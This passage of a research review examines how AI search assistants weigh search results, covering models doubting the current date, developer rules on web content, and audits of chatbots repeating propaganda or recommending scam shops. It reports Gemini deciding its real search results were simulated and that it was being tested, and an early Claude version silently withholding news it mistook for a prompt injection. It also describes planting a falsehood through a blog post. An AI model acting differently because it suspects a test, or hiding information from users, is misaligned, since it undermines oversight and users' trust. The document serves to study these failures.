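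A model with search may still doubt that the results are real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) describes using Gemini 3.0 Pro with search in February 2026. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it noted that the results had dates from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, which "screams alternate reality or satire to me". When asked about an episode of a talk show, it concluded that the results were "almost certainly simulated" and that it was being tested. It took the date in its prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence.

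jefftk found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer. The main problem was that it spent time and text treating the present as hypothetical. When asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered writing a "future forecast" framed as current news, which could have led it to present predictions as events.

In these traces, Gemini doubted true search results but still repeated them, much like the Qwen models that doubted a false result and then repeated it. Gemini was right to follow the results, so simply making models act on their doubts could cause new errors.

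Models seem to reject true results in their final answers much less often than they accept false ones. When Yang and colleagues gave their six models true search results, accuracy was 97.7% on facts that never change and 92.4% on facts that change fast. Even if every error on the fast-changing facts came from disbelief, the models would have rejected the truth less than 8% of the time, and some errors must have had other causes, such as misreading a page or answering without a search. None of the six was a Gemini model, though, and all had the date in their prompt.

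### What stating the date can and cannot fix

The date matters because it tells a model how far to trust its own memory. Suppose that a model's stored answer about who holds an office was right with probability *p*₀ when its training data ended, and that the office changes hands at an average rate of λ times a year. If the old holder does not return, the probability that the answer is still right after *t* years is

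*p* = *p*₀e^(−λ*t*).

If *p*₀ is 0.95 and the office changes hands every four years on average, λ is 0.25. After a year and a half, *p* has fallen to about 0.65, so the model should accept a conflicting search result that is 80% reliable. A model that doesn't account for the elapsed time will keep *p* at 0.95 and wrongly reject the result. For a permanent fact, λ is zero and the date makes no difference.

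To make this adjustment, a model needs both the current date and the date its training data ended. A model without a clock or search cannot know the current date unless the prompt includes it. In *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, tanaikech (2025) found that Gemini used the right date once a developer put the current time in its system instruction. The test covered the dates Gemini wrote, not whether it trusted search results.

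A model can see a date and still find a reason to dismiss it. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reports finding a note in the model's reasoning that dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and probably came from a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, Gemini apologised and then described April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now". jefftk's example is more serious because the model took a correct date as a sign that the whole situation was artificial.

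Google's suggested instructions for Gemini 3 Flash address part of the problem. The templates, reproduced in Tabbit's *Google official structured prompting agent workflow*, tell the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, adding "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another line gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025. These lines supply both dates the model needs, but the first applies to writing queries, so a model could follow it and still treat the results as fictional. A more direct instruction would say that events after January 2025 are real and that the model should expect not to recognise them.

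Giving a model the date also doesn't make it adjust its trust correctly. Every search prompt in Yang and colleagues' main experiment included the date, yet override rates were about the same for permanent and fast-changing facts.

### Obeying a page and believing it

Developers also use training and system prompts to give their models standing rules about outside text. Some rules cover whether a model should obey instructions it finds on a web page, and others cover whether it should believe the page's claims. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, include a rule of the first kind. Instructions in tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat them as information. This rule applies to an instruction on a web page to email a password, but not to a false claim about who the German chancellor is.

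In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should think and behave. Under it, Claude should treat instructions in search results and documents as information, and separately judge how reliable that material is. Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of low-quality websites. This fits the fact that a Python interpreter is usually more reliable than an unknown web page. Yang and colleagues' code experiment tests the exception for clear evidence of a fault, because a model could have found such evidence by making a rough estimate.

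Existing experiments don't make clear how much such rules help. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 adopted false search answers about half the time when they received them, but those answers appeared under the addresses of real and often reputable sites, where a rule about low-quality websites would not apply. Neither model could be compared with a version trained without the rule. Rules against obeying web pages can also unintentionally change how a model handles claims. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 treated fake news as a prompt injection and didn't mention it to the user.

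Some standing instructions are meant to reduce scrutiny. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training when the supplied context contradicts real-world facts, for example by saying that crabs are fictional. For developers who want the model to accept such context, the guide suggests a prompt that tells the model to rely only on that context and forbids it to use its own knowledge or common sense. This is useful for answering questions about a novel or a company's internal documents. In open web search, the same prompt would forbid the model to check results against its own knowledge, which was the only check that could have caught the false answers in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where every search result agreed.

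Telling a model to answer from a passage alone doesn't fully work, since the models Sun and colleagues tested were still influenced by their own beliefs when given that instruction.

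## Audits of AI search products in use

Auditors put questions to a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries, and grade the answers. Researchers chose what the model would read in the experiments, but auditors test the product with its real search engine, web pages and hidden developer instructions. They usually see only the answer and its links, so they often can't tell whether a bad answer came from the model, the search engine or the web itself.

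### Falsehoods spread by governments

The most informative audit is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote two questions in English for each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one leading ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

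In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian engine Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three show above their links.

An answer counted as a debunking if it opened with a correct yes or no or a direct challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the premise or its sources at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and one that did only some was "muddled". A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts.

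| Type of product | Responses | Failed to challenge the falsehood at all |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| Search engine links | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries | 62 | A higher share than search engine links |

The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question, and Gemini attributed the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not from audited data. Such source checking was rare in the answers Yang and colleagues collected.

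The chatbots' lead over search engines depends on how one counts muddled answers. About 45 of the 180 chatbot answers were not debunkings; 12 of these were complete failures and roughly 33 were muddled. Counting the muddled answers as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to 25%, above that of the search engines. NPR's lenient count is still the fairer comparison, because a page of search results also passed if it had a single sound link, which a user might never click. Including Yandex may also have raised the search engines' failure rate. If Yandex accounted for half of their 18 failures, the other three engines would have failed on 10% of queries, not much more than the chatbots. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, since all these figures are based on only 15 narratives.

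Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI added that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end of its answer. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that many users would scroll down to them.

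The AI summaries also debunked most of the falsehoods, but less often than the chatbots did. Google's summaries were mostly right, Bing's failed most of the time, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for all but three queries, which accounted for 27 of the 62 summaries. Bing showed one for fewer than half of its 30 queries, so its result covers at most 14 summaries. Google objected that the queries were "rare" and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links.

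NPR also checked how often the products cited state-controlled or state-aligned media. AI answers mostly cited these outlets about as often as search engines listed them. Claude cited them more often when it failed to debunk a falsehood than when it succeeded. The outlets may have contributed to these failures, or there may have been few other sources on the questions it failed.

NPR's article discusses neutral and leading questions together, so it provides no evidence on how wording affects scrutiny. It includes an informal tip from Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington, Bothell. After a chatbot's first answer, he asks it to look at the evidence and sources again, and he says the second answer is usually better. This resembles the verify instruction that Yang and colleagues tested, except that a second search on the open web can find the truth.

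### NewsGuard's other audits

NewsGuard has run similar tests since 2024. Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024) describes a June 2024 test in which ten chatbots repeated Russian disinformation in 32% of responses to 57 prompts. The chatbots often cited fake local news sites as reliable sources.

Euronews (2025) reports that the average was still about one in three in August 2025. The Decoder gives rates of 10% for Claude, 17% for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT, 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection. The published percentages all match multiples of one thirtieth, so each chatbot may have answered 30 prompts. If so, Claude and Gemini differ by two answers. Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Euronews also notes that chatbots declined to answer less often than in 2024, so some of the deterioration may have come from answering questions they would previously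 have refused.

The most recent audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found in August 2026 that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. These refusals leave users uninformed, but they are not evidence that the chatbots trusted search results.

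The Western figure of 24% is close to NPR's result. It is lower than the one-in-three rates of 2024 and 2025 even though it also includes refusals as failures, which suggests the products have improved. But the audits used different claims, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Language may also matter. When NewsGuard asked about the Taiwan petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the claim that over a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. When NPR asked in English, ChatGPT had traced the same numbers to state media. These are different products, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language, but a model searching in Mandarin will find more pages from outlets that repeat Beijing's position.

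### Fake shops and invented facts

Results are worse for questions that no fact-checker has looked into. Podqi, which sells brand protection, tested whether chatbots send shoppers to risky websites, meaning sites that impersonated real retailers, took over the names of closed ones or sold knockoffs. The Verge reported the results in November 2026, and *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) summarises them. Podqi asked about roughly 151 brands, requesting, for example, the top websites for buying a brand or its regional websites. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) puts the total at 6,795 answers.

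Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Overall, about one answer in 20 recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If each product gave a third of the answers, ChatGPT gave about 43 of the roughly 55 warnings, and the other two warned in about 3% of their answers that showed a risky site.

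Podqi has a commercial interest in these results because it sells to retailers worried about fake shops, and it also decided which sites were risky. Even if it had labelled a third of them unfairly, several percent of Perplexity's and ChatGPT's answers would still have shown a dangerous shop. That is a high rate when users may go on to enter their card details.

The 57% is a share of only the answers that showed a risky site. It is not an adoption rate, because a model that found such a site and rejected it would usually leave it out of the answer. If a product's searches returned 100 risky sites, and the model dropped 80 and recommended 11 of the other 20, Podqi's method would give a rate of 55%, although the model recommended only 11% of the risky sites returned. Gemini's low rate also doesn't show that it is the most careful of the three, because Google's search engine may have removed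 more of the bad sites before they reached Gemini.

The problem was worst for smaller brands and for questions about regional websites, where an official page may not exist. Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found an example involving Russell & Bromley, a British retailer that had closed. It no longer had an official site, and clone sites had replaced it. According to TechSpot, ChatGPT's shopping results linked to clones that took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. Some had addresses containing the word "official", according to Futurism. A model that treats this word as a sign of reliability would be easy to fool. In the DeepStress experiment, some models added the word to their queries when pages looked dubious.

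A BBC journalist showed that planting a falsehood can take little effort. He wrote a blog post falsely describing himself as a renowned hot-dog-eating champion, and ChatGPT then repeated the claim to other users. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Conditions were also close to ideal for deception, because nobody else had written about the subject and the model had no stored information about it. The model could still have detected that the only source for the flattering claim was the person it described.

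Chatbots can answer correctly even when sources are scarce. Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test with an invented brand, Xarumei. Ahrefs sells tools for improving search rankings, so it also has an interest in the subject. In the first phase, the questions assumed things that had never happened, such as a defective product. Two versions of ChatGPT answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, often by saying that the thing did not exist. Perplexity got about 40% wrong, partly because it confused Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. Copilot did well on neutral questions but badly on leading ones. These false claims came from the user, and nothing on the web supported them. The hot-dog claim did appear on a web page, which may be why ChatGPT accepted it.

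### Does search make ordinary answers more accurate?

Questions about propaganda and fake shops are a small part of what people ask. *WildSEEK*, published in August 2026, draws on real conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. The researchers labelled 3,077 information requests by hand and put them to three models through their APIs, with search on and off. They measured factuality only for requests with a concrete factual answer, using Loki, a program that splits an answer into claims, searches for evidence on each and has a language model judge each one.

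| Model | Factuality without search | Factuality with search | Highly credible sources, factual requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.890 | 0.896 | 77.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.867 | 0.916 | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.878 | 0.852 | 67.1% |

Only Gemini improved significantly with web search. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, and Claude did slightly worse. Many of the requests were probably about facts the models already knew, such as which foods are high in protein, so search could not help much. Still, the result shows that web access alone does not make a model's everyday answers more accurate.

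Gemini gained the most from search even though it retrieved the smallest share of highly credible sources. It may have used its sources more carefully, but the method offers another explanation. Loki and Gemini both search Google, so Loki may have checked some of Gemini's claims against the same pages they came from. The credibility ratings are also limited because they come from Media Bias/Fact Check, which covers Western outlets, and because they describe whole websites, not the page a model read.

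The researchers also graded answers for sycophancy, which they define to include accepting a dubious premise uncritically. The results would be useful evidence on trust, but they are reported inconsistently. The researchers write that sycophancy falls when search is on, while their table shows it rising from 9.0% to 19.1%.

For the factual requests, GPT-5.4 drew on 802 different domains, compared with 4,950 for Gemini and 5,844 for Claude. Using a short list of sites is one way to keep out bad pages without requiring the model to judge them during the conversation. It is unknown whether OpenAI's search tool or the model itself caused the narrower range.

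### When products search at all

A model that answers from memory avoids being misled by a false page but can't update outdated information. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested when five products choose to search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which was after the models' training had ended, as far as the researchers knew. Every question had a "not enough information" option.

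GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, both reasoning models, searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and got 38 of those 39 right. On the 152 news questions where it did not search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, so it often appeared to detect that it lacked the answer but still did not look it up. This resembles the behaviour of the Qwen models that flagged a search result as doubtful but did not act on it.

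Pathirage and Srijomkwan summarise this behaviour in a score. In its simpler form, which leaves out a language model's verdict on the reasoning, the score for news questions is

(searched and correct − did not search, and wrong or abstained) / all news questions.

GPT-5 mini scores 0.770 − 0.030 = 0.74, and Mistral Small scores 0.199 − 0.576 = −0.38. The score penalises abstaining without a search as heavily as a wrong answer, which is harsh because a user would much prefer the abstention.

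The models searched more often when a news question contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of questions with a cue and 82% of those without one, Grok 4 Fast on 99% and 77%, and Mistral Small on 34% and 2%. Users who want current information may therefore get it more reliably by writing "latest" or giving a date. However, the questions with cues also differed in other ways, so the test does not prove that adding a cue to the same question would help.

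The products also received different instructions. Most were told to search only for current or obscure information, but a coding error kept this instruction from GPT-5 mini. Grok 4 Fast received it and searched as often as GPT-5 mini, so the instruction alone doesn't explain why Mistral Small searched less. Pathirage and Srijomkwan could not measure Gemini 2.5 Flash's searches because of another error, and they consider their results for Claude 3.5 Haiku unreliable.

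### Two early verdicts

Two assessments from spring 2025 reached opposite conclusions about AI search. In March, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported tests of eight tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries. The task was easy with a search engine, because the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results.

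The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined to answer. They also invented links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals. Paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than free ones. The test measured how well the tools found and attributed sources, not whether they believed false ones, but attribution still matters here because a reader can't judge a claim's source if the citation is wrong.

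Attribution is still a weakness, and Meta AI's mistake about Le Point is a recent example. A paper from Washington University in St. Louis, which NPR and Abu-Fadel both describe, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabrications. The tools' tendency to answer rather than decline reappeared later in the SMeL Test, where o3 repeated claims from bad sources almost every time.

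The software developer Simon Willison was much more positive in *AI assisted search-based research actually works now* (Willison, 2025), published on April 21, 2025, five days after OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with search. He wrote that he had not yet spotted a hallucination in the two models' answers. He thought earlier products had failed mainly because the web is full of junk, and his hunch was that o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro might be the first to cross a "gullibility-resistance threshold". He still expected mistakes, but said he might skip his own checks when little was at stake.

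Willison's best example helps to explain his optimism. He asked o4-mini to update some code to use Google's new programming library, and it searched for 21 seconds, found the official instructions and wrote working code. His view has held up well for questions like this, where nobody has a reason to publish false documentation and bad code would probably fail at once.

In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, a single planted article eliminated most of o3's correct answers. o3 also failed most of the SealQA questions, even with ChatGPT's search tool. The SMeL Test found some of the judgment Willison noticed, but o3 used it mainly when it already had a better source.

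### Why audits and experiments disagree

The chatbots NPR tested failed completely in 7% of responses, while models in Yang and colleagues' main experiment adopted 68% of the confusable false answers they received. Much of this gap arises because the first figure is a share of all responses and the second is a share of only the false answers the models received. As with the citations of Russian state media, the overall rate depends on how often bad material turns up and how often the model uses it.

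Yang and colleagues altered every result, but in NPR's test, every relevant link was false on only 15% of the first pages of search results. If the chatbots had seen similar pages and accepted unanimous falsehoods 68% of the time, they would have failed on about 10% of questions. At the 49% to 59% adoption rates of the four stronger models, they would have failed on 7% to 9%. This is only an illustration, because chatbots run their own queries and often more than one. But it shows that a chatbot could do as well as NPR found and still be as trusting as the models in the experiments.

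Prominent falsehoods also tend to have a correction online. Wack and colleagues, whose work Abu-Fadel describes, studied false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest, so they failed to reject a narrative more than three times as often when it had no fact-check. This difference may be partly because fact-checkers choose the most prominent claims, or because their articles enter the models' training data.

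A fact-check is also unusually easy for a model to use, because it names the false claim, closely matches the user's question and gives the verdict in its headline. A model that just repeated the most relevant page would often debunk the falsehood without assessing any source. A good score on well-known propaganda is therefore weak evidence that a model scrutinizes its sources, although ChatGPT's remark about Chinese state media shows that some answers did involve such scrutiny.

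Search engines also rank many unreliable sites low, so a model in ordinary use receives far fewer of them than one in an experiment. This protection is weakest on obscure subjects. NewsGuard's analysts argue in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that a handful of unreliable sources can shape an answer when coverage is thin or scattered across languages. That describes the coverage of small brands, closed shops and a journalist's eating record, and of many questions for which people most need a search tool.

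The choice of questions makes it hard to generalise from any of these rates. NPR and NewsGuard picked subjects where they knew falsehoods were circulating, and Podqi picked a market full of counterfeits, so their rates don't show how often errors occur on ordinary questions. *WildSEEK* used ordinary questions but did not record which results were false.

Audits also rarely separate the model from the search engine. Bing's poor summaries could reflect a weak model, bad search results or the need to answer in a few lines. NPR and Podqi name the products they tested but don't report how much the models reasoned before answering, so their results can't show whether reasoning made the chatbots more careful. Companies also change their products in response to audits. Failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft no longer produce a summary in Bing, and Google has updated some of its responses,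 so repeating the same questions would partly measure those changes. An auditor could avoid most of these problems by saving the pages each search returned and giving them to the same model at several levels of reasoning effort.
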